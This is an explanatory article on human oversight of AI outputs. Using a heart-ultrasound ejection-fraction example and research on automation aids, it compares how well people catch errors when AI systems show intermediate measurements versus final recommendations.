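# Intermediate measurements or final recommendations: which AI outputs can people check?

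## What separates a measurement from a recommendation?

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), a person, called the overseer, accepts, corrects or rejects what an AI system produces. Some systems give the overseer a recommendation, which is a final judgment or a proposed action, such as "malignant" or "approve". Others report intermediate measurements, which are quantities or features used to reach a judgment, such as a traced outline, a volume or a count. A separate step, the decision rule, turns these measurements into a judgment. A person, a fixed formula or another model can carry out that step.

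The second design is meant to help people catch more errors by letting them compare the output with the evidence. Few experiments test this directly, partly because there is no sharp line between the two designs. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) describes one end of the range, where an end-to-end recommendation goes "straight from the input data" to the final decision and involves the user only afterwards. The paper's alternative, process-oriented support, helps people work through the task themselves. This category is broader than measurement, since it also includes a chatbot that asks stock investors reflective questions without measuring anything.

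### From an outline to a treatment

An ultrasound scan of the heart contains the whole range in a small space. The left ventricle is the chamber that pumps blood to the body. Its ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the full chamber that leaves with each beat:

ejection fraction = (full volume − emptied volume) / full volume

To get the volumes, a clinician or a program traces the inner border of the chamber on two video frames, one when it is fullest and one when it is emptiest. The frames are flat, so a formula has to estimate the third dimension. *Left Ventricular Ejection Fraction in Heart Failure* (Freire and Vaz da Silva, 2026) points out that the usual formula assumes a regular, roughly ellipsoid chamber, and that disease often distorts this shape. The calculated volume can therefore be wrong even when the outline is accurate.

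Suppose the AI reports 120 ml when the ventricle is full and 54 ml when it has emptied. The ejection fraction is (120 − 54)/120, or 55%. If the AI draws the outline too large in the second frame and reports 72 ml, the ejection fraction falls to 40%. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) guidelines, published in August, label heart failure "preserved" when the ejection fraction is 50% or more and "reduced" when it is lower. This one tracing error therefore changes the patient's label, which doctors use in part to choose treatments. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Ultrasound*, a 2026 review, gives an average volume error of 9.5 ml for neural networks on one public set of scans. The 18 ml error here is about twice that, which is large but not absurd.

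The software could present this faulty result in at least six ways.

| Output | In the heart scan | What the overseer can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Marked-up evidence | An outline on the video frame | The visible border of the chamber |
| Quantity | 72 ml; ejection fraction 40% | A fresh tracing, or an estimate by eye |
| Score | "94% probability of reduced ejection fraction" | Nothing specific in this scan |
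| Category | "Reduced" | The number and the cut-off, if the software displays them |
| Advised action | "Start treatment for reduced ejection fraction" | The category and the patient's history |
| Action taken | The software places the order | The consequences |

An overseer who looks at the first row can see that the line runs outside the chamber. With only the word "reduced", the overseer would have to go back to the video and trace the ventricle again to find the error, which is the work the software was meant to save.

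Real systems often produce several of these outputs together. *Advances in treatment and diagnosis of vision impairment*, an editorial in the journal EBioMedicine, describes an eye-scan system from Moorfields Eye Hospital and Google DeepMind. One network marks the signs of disease on the scan. A second uses those markings to give a diagnosis, a referral grade from "urgent" down to "observation", and a confidence figure.

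A category also depends on a convention that is independent of the scan. A patient whose heart volumes are 120 ml and 66 ml has an ejection fraction of 45%. Until August 2026, the European label for this was "mildly reduced", which covered 41% to 49%. The new guidelines abolished that class, so the same heart, traced the same way, is now "reduced". Two months earlier, an international consensus document had moved away from fixed numerical thresholds altogether, according to *Top Things to Know*, Mills and Singh's (2026) summary for the American Heart Association. A cardiologist who objects to "reduced" may therefore be objecting to the tracing or to the rule, and software that displays only the word gives no way to tell which is at fault.

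### Intermediate, checkable, and actually used

The outline in this example has three properties that are easy to confuse, though an output can have one without the others. The outline is intermediate because it is a step toward the judgment. The overseer can check it against the video. And the judgment depends on it, because moving the line changes the ejection fraction.

Whether a quantity is intermediate depends on where the process ends. The ejection fraction is the final output of a program that measures hearts, but it is one of several inputs when a cardiologist decides whether a patient should get an implanted defibrillator.

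Checking has limits even when the evidence is visible. Ouyang, He and colleagues (2020), in *Video-based AI for beat-to-beat assessment of cardiac function*, cite differences between human readers of 7.6% to 13.9%, while Freire and Vaz da Silva give a usual range of 5% to 8%. A reader who gets 52% where the software gets 55% therefore has no good reason to call either value wrong. The 15-point error in the example lies outside both ranges. The human value is also not always the better one. Ouyang and colleagues took the videos on which their model differed most from the original human reading and asked clinicians to judge the two values blind. The clinicians preferred the model's value in 43% of those videos.

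Dependence is the property that is easiest to misjudge from a screen, as EchoNet-Dynamic, the system built by Ouyang and colleagues, shows. One network traces the ventricle in every frame, and a second predicts the ejection fraction from the raw video. The system uses the changing area of the outline to locate each heartbeat, then averages the second network's estimates over the beats. The outline therefore helps determine which stretches of video the second network receives, but the ejection fraction isn't calculated from the volumes inside it. Ouyang and colleagues present the tracing as a useful point for "physician oversight". But if the system had found the beats correctly, redrawing a bad outline wouldn't change the ejection fraction. The ejection fraction could also be wrong even if the outline were perfect.

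Compare the pipeline in *Development of automated neural network prediction for echocardiographic left ventricular ejection fraction*. There a network traces the chamber, a second model estimates its length from the tracing, a formula combines length and area into volumes, and the volumes give the ejection fraction. A fixed rule then labels anything below 40% as reduced. Here a corrected outline changes everything downstream. (The faulty scan in the example, at exactly 40%, would just escape that label, which is another reminder of how much the rule contributes.)

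Why would anyone build the first kind? The usual answer is accuracy. *Learning from Scarce Labels* (2026) gives the failings of geometric formulas as a motive for models that go from video to ejection fraction "without explicit intermediate measurements". Farhadi Khouzani, La Plante and colleagues (2026), in *The segmentation ceiling*, worked out how much tracing errors should cost. Write EF for the true ejection fraction as a fraction of one, e₁ for the relative error in the full volume and e₂ for the relative error in the emptied volume. For small errors,

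estimated EF ≈ EF − (1 − EF) × (e₂ − e₁)

In the example, e₁ is zero and e₂ is one third, since 72 is a third more than 54, so the estimate drops by 0.45 × 1/3, or 15 points. The error in the estimate depends on the difference between e₁ and e₂. If the software overstated both volumes by a third, it would report 160 ml and 72 ml, and an overseer would see two bad outlines even though the ejection fraction was still correct at 55%.

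Farhadi Khouzani and colleagues then measured a typical tracing network on the EchoNet-Dynamic videos. They calculated that its errors would put the ejection fraction off by about 5.4 points, against about 4.1 for their direct video model. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 5.4 is a standard deviation and the 4.1 is a mean absolute error, which comes out smaller for the same set of mistakes. The direct model's root-mean-square error, a fairer match, is 5.39 points, so on that scale the two routes are about equally accurate. Their experiments are better evidence, since they tried four ways of feeding outline or area information into the video model and none improved on the raw video. That is a reason to doubt that outlines make such a model more accurate, but much weaker evidence that a system loses accuracy by computing its answer from them.

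An overseer usually can't check a confidence score, and the software's label usually doesn't depend on it. If the software prints "94% confident" beside "reduced", the overseer can't use the scan to confirm or refute the 94%; only a long run of cases could show whether such scores are reliable. The label may not depend on the score because software can compute the score separately, after the prediction. Farhadi Khouzani and colleagues tested one common method that does this, which reruns the model with random parts switched off and uses the spread of the answers as its uncertainty. The spread was unrelated to the model's actual error. They got informative values from a different method, in which they trained the network to predict its own variance along with the ejection fraction. But even a good score only helps the overseer choose which scans to recheck, and the overseer still has to find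 the bad outline.

Written rationales vary more in how easily people can check them. A sentence such as "reduced, because the walls contract weakly" looks like a step in an argument, but a model can produce it after selecting the label, and "weakly" is hard to compare with anything exact. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, note that an explanation can be wrong when the prediction is right, and vice versa. A rationale that cites the 72 ml and links to the outline is much easier to check. To test separately whether the label depends on that volume, one can change the cited figure to 54 ml and run the last step again. If the label is still "reduced", it didn't depend on the cited volume. Concept bottleneck models have this dependence built in, because they predict named features first and compute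 their answer from those features.

### The four stages of automation

Much of the older research on oversight comes from aviation and process control, and it sorts systems differently. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a scheme for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides a machine's work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, so a hospital might automate the analysis completely and leave the choice of treatment entirely to a doctor.

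For the heart scan, acquiring information means recording the video and perhaps picking out the two frames that matter. Everything between that and a recommendation is analysis, the second stage: the outline, the volumes, the ejection fraction, the score and the word "reduced". In this scheme, a diagnosis is also analysis because it assesses the patient's state. Choosing an action means recommending a drug, and carrying it out means placing the order.

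This makes it easy to misread the experiments. Researchers in this tradition who compare "information" aids with "decision" aids typically test a description of the situation against advice on what to do. If the description worked better, that would support telling a doctor "reduced ejection fraction" rather than which drug to start. It would provide little evidence about whether to display the outline instead of the diagnosis, because both count as information.

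### Counting the errors that people catch

Overreliance means accepting a wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. Both terms describe outcomes, whereas automation bias is a tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or to stop looking for such evidence. Automation bias can cause overreliance, but people can also accept a wrong output because they can't tell it is wrong. A doctor who accepts "reduced" without opening the video may be showing automation bias, while one who studies a blurred video at length and still accepts the wrong answer may simply have been unable to see the error.

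Two rates describe how well oversight works. The catch rate is the share of the system's errors that the overseer notices and corrects. The false alarm rate is the share of the system's correct outputs that the overseer flags or changes. Neither means much alone. For example, an overseer who rejects everything will notice every error.

The accuracy of the person and the system together is a poor substitute for these rates. If an AI labels 90 of 100 scans correctly, a reader who accepts every label ends with 90 correct. A second reader who corrects 8 of the 10 errors but wrongly changes 8 of the 90 correct labels also ends with 90. The first reader has a catch rate of zero, while the second has a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of about 9%. If a better model makes only 2 errors in 100, the first reader's accuracy rises to 98%, though that reader still catches nothing.

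Agreement figures have a similar weakness. Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of the 22 studies in their review reported the accuracy of final decisions, and 8 reported how often people agreed with the AI. Neither measure distinguishes good reliance from bad. The wider literature is probably worse, since the review excluded studies that used only such measures.

Even a direct count of overreliance can mislead. Suppose a cardiologist working alone would also have traced the emptied ventricle at 72 ml. If the AI's answer is "reduced" and the cardiologist agrees, the traditional method counts a case of overreliance, although the AI may have had no influence. To separate influence from coincidence, researchers record people's decisions before showing them the AI's answer. They can then count how often people who started out right stay right despite wrong advice, and how often people who started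 out wrong switch to correct advice. Of the 22 studies, 20 used this two-step procedure. Its drawback is that people must first do the task unaided, whereas an overseer who uses software to save labour will often see its answer before forming their own. Most of the participants were also novices, and only 2 of the studies used people with relevant expertise.

It is also hard to decide what counts as an error when comparing the two designs. A slightly loose outline might move the ejection fraction from 55% to 53% and leave the label at "preserved". A reader who redraws it corrects the measurement without changing the judgment, so an experiment that counted redrawn outlines in one group and rejected labels in the other would overstate the benefit of showing measurements. A fairer test would put the same faulty tracing in both groups' scans, show one group the outline and the other only the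 word "reduced", and count how many people in each group reach the right final judgment. It would also need enough correctly traced scans to measure false alarms.

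## Why might a measurement be easier to check, and when is it not?

Suppose one group of cardiologists sees the badly traced outline and another sees only the word "reduced". The expectation that the first group will catch more errors rests on four assumptions: (1) the overseer can compare the measurement with evidence; (2) the comparison takes less work than redoing the whole task; (3) a mismatch shows where the error is; and (4) after correcting the measurement, the overseer still makes the judgment, instead of approving one that the software has already made. All four are roughly true of the heart scan, but each fails in other cases.

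### Comparing the output with evidence

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) builds a theory of AI explanations on this comparison. Researchers had expected that explaining an AI's advice would help people spot bad advice, but in experiments it mostly hadn't. To account for these results, Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. A description of how the AI reached its answer usually doesn't do that.

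Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. If an AI's only output is that there is a way through, a person has to solve the maze or trust the answer. If the AI also draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. They contrast this with a film review that an AI wrongly labels as positive. The software highlights the phrases that most influenced the label, and these praise the special effects. A reader can see that the phrases are in the review, but they aren't enough to show whether the label is right, because the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible.

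Fok and Weld's table of earlier experiments covers 29 tasks. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, the team did better than either alone, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence score. Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves after the results were known, so the pattern is a hypothesis that fits old data and still needs a test.

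Verification has limits even in a maze. A path that crosses a wall shows that the AI's evidence is bad, but there may still be another way out. Similarly, a bad outline shows that an ejection fraction of 40% is unsupported, but it doesn't show that the true value is 55%. Fok and Weld also describe a harder maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest. A path to the recommended exit proves only that someone can reach it. They conjecture that drawing the shortest path to all three exits would solve the problem. This would only partly help, because the person would still have to trust that each path was the shortest to its exit.

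They also argue that for a single decision it matters less whether an explanation reflects how the AI reached its answer. That is true of the maze, since a legal path proves there is a way out however the AI found it, but not of EchoNet-Dynamic, the heart-scan system that can show a perfect outline beside a wrong ejection fraction. The overseer would have to recalculate the ejection fraction from the outline to learn anything about the answer.

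The evidence also has to be independent of the software, which is a serious problem when an agent supplies the measurements used to oversee it. A person who compares an output only with a general sense of what looks right has no independent evidence. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that studies disagree about people who check AI-written analyses by looking over the resulting data. Some describe this as a successful check, and others as a way people become overconfident in wrong results. They probably disagree because a table can have sensible columns and plausible values and still be wrong.

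### The price of a check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice. In their account people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, often without being aware of it. They put the idea in words, but a crude formula would be that checking pays when

p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, q is the chance that a check would catch the error, L is the loss that a caught error avoids, and c is the cost of the check. If a wrong label costs $100, the AI errs 10% of the time and a check catches 30% of its errors, then the check is worth $3. An overseer whose time for it costs $5 has a reason to skip it.

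Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 online participants. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with a suggestion from a simulated AI. The AI was normally right 80% of the time, close to people's 83.5% accuracy in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw a path to it drawn on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

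On mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the drawn path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On 50 by 50 mazes, it reduced this overreliance by an estimated 1.74 (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76) on the statistical model's own scale, which is not in percentage points. Raising the bonus for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance by an estimated 0.93 on the same scale (95% credible interval 0.41 to 1.46). This suggests that people have some control over whether they defer to a machine.

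The researchers also wrote the path out as a list of directions, such as "left, left, up, right". People accepted more wrong exits with the list than with the drawn path, and in an exploratory comparison the list was no better than the bare suggestion. In another experiment, participants could give up part of their pay for an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a drawn path than for a written one.

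An intermediate measurement can still be hard to check. The written directions contained the whole path, and people could inspect every step, but following them across the maze took too much work. A volume of 72 ml printed without its outline is also hard to check, because the overseer would have to trace the chamber again to do it properly.

At the other extreme, Vasconcelos and colleagues coloured the path blue from the point where it went through a wall. None of the people who saw this accepted a wrong exit, but there were only 15 of them. If a system could mark its own errors like this, people would hardly need to look for them.

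The other explanations were also idealized. Every wrong answer came with a visible fault that a careful reader could find, and Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real systems don't provide such explanations. They had previously tried a similar experiment with questions about Wikipedia passages, but stopped it early when no large effect appeared. In one group, at least 17 of 57 participants wrote that they had skimmed, scanned or searched the text. An explanation can't save much effort when the task is already that easy. Because participants always saw the suggested exit, the experiments test the effect of adding checkable evidence to a recommendation, but not the effect of giving the evidence alone.

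### Finding the error and correcting it

A doctor who doubts the word "reduced" has no obvious place to start checking. Separate steps should help, and Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how well people use them in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) They gave 125 students ten step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems, nine of which contained a planted error. The students had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

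Students judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly and named the exact faulty step 66.1% of the time when the steps were in ordinary text. When the same steps were drawn as a diagram of linked quantities, the figures were 85.6% and 85.2%. So people can often locate an error, and the layout affects how often they do. But every group saw the steps, so the experiment doesn't compare seeing the steps with seeing only the answer. It also provides little information about false alarms, because 90% of the solutions were wrong. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored higher than any of the four groups.

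Some errors don't show up in any single part of a measurement. Suppose the software takes the full volume from one heartbeat and the emptied volume from a different, abnormal one. Both outlines can match their video frames exactly while the ejection fraction is wrong, so an overseer who checks the outlines one at a time will pass them both.

Someone who notices an error may still be unable to correct it. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes with help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both always know when the AI is wrong, but they then have to classify the image themselves, so the AI raises Avery's accuracy only from 80% to 82% and Blake's from 50% to 55%. Measurements have an advantage if the overseer can repair them more easily than the final answer, as when a doctor redraws part of a border.

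*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) offers some indirect evidence on whether it matters who makes the judgment. On 122 low-confidence questions, showing people the model's two candidate answers raised their accuracy where the model was right. On the 76 questions where it was wrong, they gained nothing meaningful. People who answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the model's answers didn't show this pattern. That is a reason to hide the model's conclusion, but in this experiment people supplied the intermediate answers themselves. When the AI supplies them, the overseer may stay too close to its values, as can also happen with contours in radiotherapy. And if the software prints "reduced" beside the outline, the doctor is again approving a judgment instead of making one.

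### How errors add up

A simple calculation shows how much depends on these assumptions. All of its numbers are invented.

Suppose a recommendation is wrong in 10% of cases and the overseer catches 30% of the errors. Uncorrected errors then remain in 0.10 × 0.70, or 7%, of cases. Now suppose the software reports six measurements instead. Each is wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others, and the overseer catches 60% of the errors because they are easier to see. Each measurement therefore has an uncorrected error in 0.8% of cases. If any one of these errors spoils the decision, the share of spoiled decisions is

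1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.40)⁶ = 1 − 0.992⁶ = 4.7%

The whole gain comes from the higher catch rate. Before anyone checks, 11.4% of cases have at least one wrong measurement, slightly more than the 10% with a wrong recommendation. If the overseer caught only 30% of the measurement errors, 8.1% of decisions would be wrong. The overseer has to catch about 40% of them to match the 7% error rate for checked recommendations.

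This assumes that the decision rule is perfect and that the six measurements cover everything relevant. Checking the measurements can't reveal a badly chosen cut-off or a symptom that nobody recorded. If problems like these cause errors in about 2.4% of the cases that would otherwise be right, the total error rate returns to 7%, which removes the advantage of checking measurements.

Gaps in coverage can be large. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of food-benefit payments in the United States, with an AI that flags likely errors for staff to correct. Some types of error were invisible to the AI. Even when it found every error it could detect in principle, AI review alone brought 21 jurisdictions to their target. Adding ordinary review of the unflagged cases raised this to 27. Mathematics has a similar gap. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization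 of mathematics with Lean* point out that a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a formal proof, can't guarantee that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

More checks also produce more false alarms. If the overseer wrongly flags 5% of correct measurements, then 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%, of cases with all six measurements correct get at least one false alarm. With a single recommendation and the same false alarm rate, 5% of correct cases would get one. Some false alarms only waste time, but if one in ten leads the overseer to replace a correct value with a wrong one that makes the decision wrong, both designs end with about 7.5% of decisions wrong, which again removes the advantage. To limit false alarms to 5% of correct cases, the overseer would need a false alarm rate of about 0.85% on each measurement.

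Independence is the least realistic assumption, but dropping it doesn't always increase the share of decisions spoiled. If one blurred video ruins all six measurements, the errors fall in fewer cases. At the extreme, all the uncorrected errors coincide and spoil only 0.8% of decisions. However the errors are correlated, the figure can't exceed 6 × 0.8%, or 4.8%, as long as each measurement's error and catch rates stay the same.

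Those catch rates may not hold, however, because the overseer's mistakes can be correlated with the software's. Blur that misleads the software is likely to mislead the person too. An experiment that plants obvious errors could therefore find a 60% catch rate that nobody would achieve on the software's real errors. A second overseer may not help much. If two people each miss 40% of errors independently, together they miss 16%, but if they struggle with the same images, they could still miss close to 40%.

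*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because voting increases errors when the typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

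Students missed fewer cancerous cells when those cells were more common. The six-measurement design makes errors rarer in each output, because it replaces one output that is wrong 10% of the time with six that are each wrong 2% of the time. People might therefore catch a smaller share of the errors, and the design depends on people catching them. The students weren't checking an AI's work, so whether this happens with AI outputs still needs to be tested.

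For measurements to improve oversight, the checks must be quick, the evidence must be independent of the software, the measurements must cover everything relevant to the decision, the decision rule must be sound, and the overseer must actually do the checks. Experimenters can time the checks and give reviewers the raw input. They should also plant some errors in the decision rule and some in facts that the software never measured, because planting errors only in the measurements would make the design look better than it is.

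### Whether the overseer looks

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they did it at least some of the time. But in *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-based personnel selection, participants rarely opened the most detailed evidence, even though it was a click away. A control group of 28 people averaged 27.5 clicks at the second level of detail in one task but only 1.7 at the third and deepest level. A group warned about system errors averaged 3.1 clicks at the deepest level.

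Compulsory checks don't guarantee attention either. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a literature-review tool that makes users stop at checkpoints, yet 22 of 63 participants reported high trust in its summaries without further checking. That is a stated attitude, so some of them may still have checked carefully. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes a harder problem, "looking-but-not-seeing", in which participants in some experiments accepted wrong advice after opening information that was sufficient to refute it. Good presentation can also encourage misplaced trust. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which experts on knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) put too much trust in wrong answers that came with helpful-looking visualisations.

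Seeing the system fail may help people catch later defects, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. They resolved 12 of 24 defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that a catch rate measured just after a failure could be far too high.

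The cost-benefit account gives a reason for lapses like these. With the invented numbers and a $100 loss, a check on the recommendation was worth $3. A check on one measurement is worth 0.02 × 0.60 × $100, or $1.20, so the overseer has the same reason to do it only if it costs less than half as much. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a related result for paid workers who correct an AI's output. If pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the pay needed to keep people trying grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. For a simple payment per correct answer, the minimum grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate, so cutting that rate from 10% to 2% raises the lower bound fivefold. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes an earlier version of the argument by Hamsa Bastani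 and Gérard Cachon.

People may also stop checking suddenly. In the formal model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a small change in the ability of the worker or the AI can make the worker switch from checking the AI's output to accepting it unchecked. Both models assume that workers calculate their own advantage. A doctor has other reasons to check, including the risk of harm to a patient, but the effect of the 50-cent bonus suggests that incentives do influence how carefully people check.

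Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying workers a bonus for correcting them. The reward for effort then depends on how often the organisation plants errors rather than how often the AI makes them. In the simplest version of their model, the catch rate equals the share of tasks with planted errors multiplied by the value of the bonus to the worker. This works only if workers cannot tell planted errors from real ones. If the planted outlines were all wildly wrong, for example, a cardiologist could collect every bonus at a glance and still miss an outline that was 18 ml too large.

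## What happened when cockpit and control-room aids described the situation instead of advising action?

Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the rear, and the pilot must respond differently in each case. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) used this problem to compare a status display, which showed where the ice was, with a command display, which also showed what to do about it. Nine of the 27 pilots had the status display, nine had the command display and nine had no aid. Each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing, and the aids were sometimes wrong.

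Both the status and command displays helped when the information was correct. When it was wrong, pilots with either display handled the icing worse than pilots with no aid. The loss was greater with the command display, and also when the type of icing was unfamiliar. According to Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, the loss occurred mainly because pilots followed the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

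That is a good argument for withholding advice but a weaker one for showing measurements, because "ice on the tailplane" is already a diagnosis, like "reduced" in the heart scan. Neither group of pilots had a display of the measurements from which the aid inferred the ice.

The result fits the idea that people catch more errors when they make the last step themselves. A pilot who is told only where the ice is supposed to be still has to choose a response, and while choosing may notice that the aircraft isn't handling as it should. A pilot given a command can carry it out without making that choice, and to check it would have to work backwards to the condition it assumes. Sarter and Schroeder's comparison doesn't isolate this explanation, and with nine pilots in each group it can't give a precise estimate of how much the advice worsened performance.

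Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in a simulated command-and-control task. They compared an aid that only organised information with three that gave progressively more help with the decision. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, every aid improved performance when it was right. Wrong advice made decisions less accurate than those people made unaided, and the loss was largest when the aid named a single best option. Crocoll and Coury had already compared status information with recommendations in a 1990 experiment with students.

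### Pooling 18 experiments

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined these three experiments with 15 others in a meta-analysis of how performance changes with the degree of automation. The degree is higher when a machine takes over a later stage of the work or does more within a stage, so an aid that diagnoses a fault and recommends a repair has a higher degree of automation than one that only diagnoses it.

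Most of the original papers didn't report effect sizes, so the researchers worked with ranks. Within each experiment, they ordered the conditions from least to most automated, with unaided work at the bottom. They then ordered the same conditions by performance, but counted a difference only if it was statistically significant. Otherwise the conditions tied. Kendall's tau measures how well two such orderings agree. In the form that allows for ties, it is

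tau = (C − D) / √(N × M)

where C is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition did better, D is the number in which it did worse, N is the number of pairs that differ in automation, and M is the number that differ in performance. Suppose an experiment compares three aids, and the most automated one beats the other two, which tie. Then C is 2, D is 0, N is 3 and M is 2, so tau is 2/√6, or 0.82. A value of 1 means that performance rose with every step of automation, and −1 means that it fell with every step.

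Ranking made very different experiments comparable, but it discarded the size of each effect. An aid that reduced errors by a tenth and one that eliminated them would get the same score if both differences were statistically significant. A real effect would count as zero if the experiment was too small to detect it.

Across the 16 experiments that measured routine performance, people generally did better with more automation while the aid worked (average tau 0.509). Nine experiments measured performance after the automation broke down, and in those, people generally did worse if they had had more automation (average tau −0.337). Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls.

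A breakdown here means that the aid stopped working and people had to do its job by hand. In the heart clinic, the equivalent would be a software crash that leaves a cardiologist to trace the ventricle after months without practice. The failure is obvious because the outline is missing. If the software draws a wrong outline instead, the cardiologist must first notice the error. Noticing a bad outline and tracing a correct one are different skills, and a cardiologist may have either without the other.

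Onnasch and colleagues counted following wrong advice as a sign of lost situation awareness, meaning that the person no longer had an accurate picture of what was going on. The average tau for awareness was −0.294 over 11 experiments. This is closer to a measure of how often people catch wrong outputs, but it combines those errors with other signs of lost awareness, including tests and questionnaires about the situation.

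The three experiments described above entered the meta-analysis only through measures taken while the aids worked properly, and they didn't contribute to the averages for breakdowns or awareness. Sarter and Schroeder's experiment supplied a single tau of 1 for routine performance. The finding that wrong commands do more damage than wrong status information is therefore separate from the lumberjack effect, and the pooled figures don't confirm it.

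To find the point at which the harm increases, Onnasch and colleagues also singled out six experiments in which one aid stopped at analysis and another went on to choose an action. In these experiments, the benefit in routine work was larger (a tau of 0.68) and the harm after a breakdown was much larger (−0.90). They concluded that people are most vulnerable once an aid starts choosing actions for them.

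That conclusion rests on little data. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after the aid failed, and both came from the same Berlin group. In one, by Manzey and colleagues, people whose aid had recommended actions performed as well without it as people whose aid had only diagnosed the problem. Performance declined in a third group, whose aid had also carried out the actions, so the decline began one step later than the proposed boundary.

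### When the diagnosis itself is wrong

The same experiment tested more directly whether people catch an aid's errors. Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When an alarm went off, the students had to find the cause, such as a leaking or blocked valve, and order the right repair. They could click on a tank, flow meter or graph to see its reading for ten seconds, and two to four readings were enough to identify most faults.

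Fourteen students worked without an aid. The other 42 had one of three aids, which all displayed the same finished diagnosis and differed only in what came after it. The students knew the aid was imperfect, and the researchers had told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly, then misdiagnosed the next.

| What the aid did | Students who got that fault wrong |
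|---|---|
| Nothing (no aid) | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosed it and listed the actions to take | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosed it, listed the actions and carried them out once approved | 5 of 14 |

Having a diagnosis made a large difference, but adding advice or action to it made no clear difference. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect. If one group of 14 had 6 errors, another group of 14 would need either no errors or at least 12 for the difference to be significant by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that advice is harmless, but it still gives reason to doubt that withholding advice is enough, because many students accepted the finished diagnosis whether or not a recommendation followed.

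Onnasch and colleagues nevertheless counted this experiment among their stronger cases of awareness falling as automation rises, with a tau of −0.707. The formula gives this value if the unaided students did better than all three aided groups and those groups tied. Six pairs of groups then differ in automation and three differ in performance, all in favour of the unaided students, so tau is −3/√18. The score therefore probably reflects the difference between having an aid and having none, rather than differences between the aids.

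The unaided students had the readings but no diagnosis, so they are the closest comparison here to people who work from measurements. They did better than the aided groups on the fault that the aid got wrong, but worse on the ordinary faults. Over the three periods when the aids were in use, they diagnosed about 91% of the ordinary faults correctly, against nearly 100% in the aided groups. The aided students caught 24 of the 42 wrong diagnoses, or 57%. If that rate held, and everyone who rejected a wrong diagnosis then found the right one, the aid could have been wrong about one time in five before the unaided students did better overall. Whether the diagnosis is worth having therefore depends on how often it is wrong and whether its errors do more harm than the ones people make alone.

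The aids did change how people checked. Students whose aid would carry out the repair took an average of 20.9 seconds to order the correct one, compared with about 28 seconds in the other two aided groups, although all three groups judged the same kind of diagnosis. Students also checked less when checking was harder. They looked at 97.6% of the necessary evidence when two readings were enough, and at 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system and watch what happened. In these hardest cases, the group with the most automated aid tended to look at the readings but skip the interventions. This fits the account in which people weigh the effort of a check against its value to them.

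Incomplete checking explains less than half of the errors. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to refute it. A log of clicks would have shown both these 11 and the students who caught the error opening the readings they needed. But the 11 spent about as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right, while the students who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't fit.

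### Three ways to accept a wrong diagnosis

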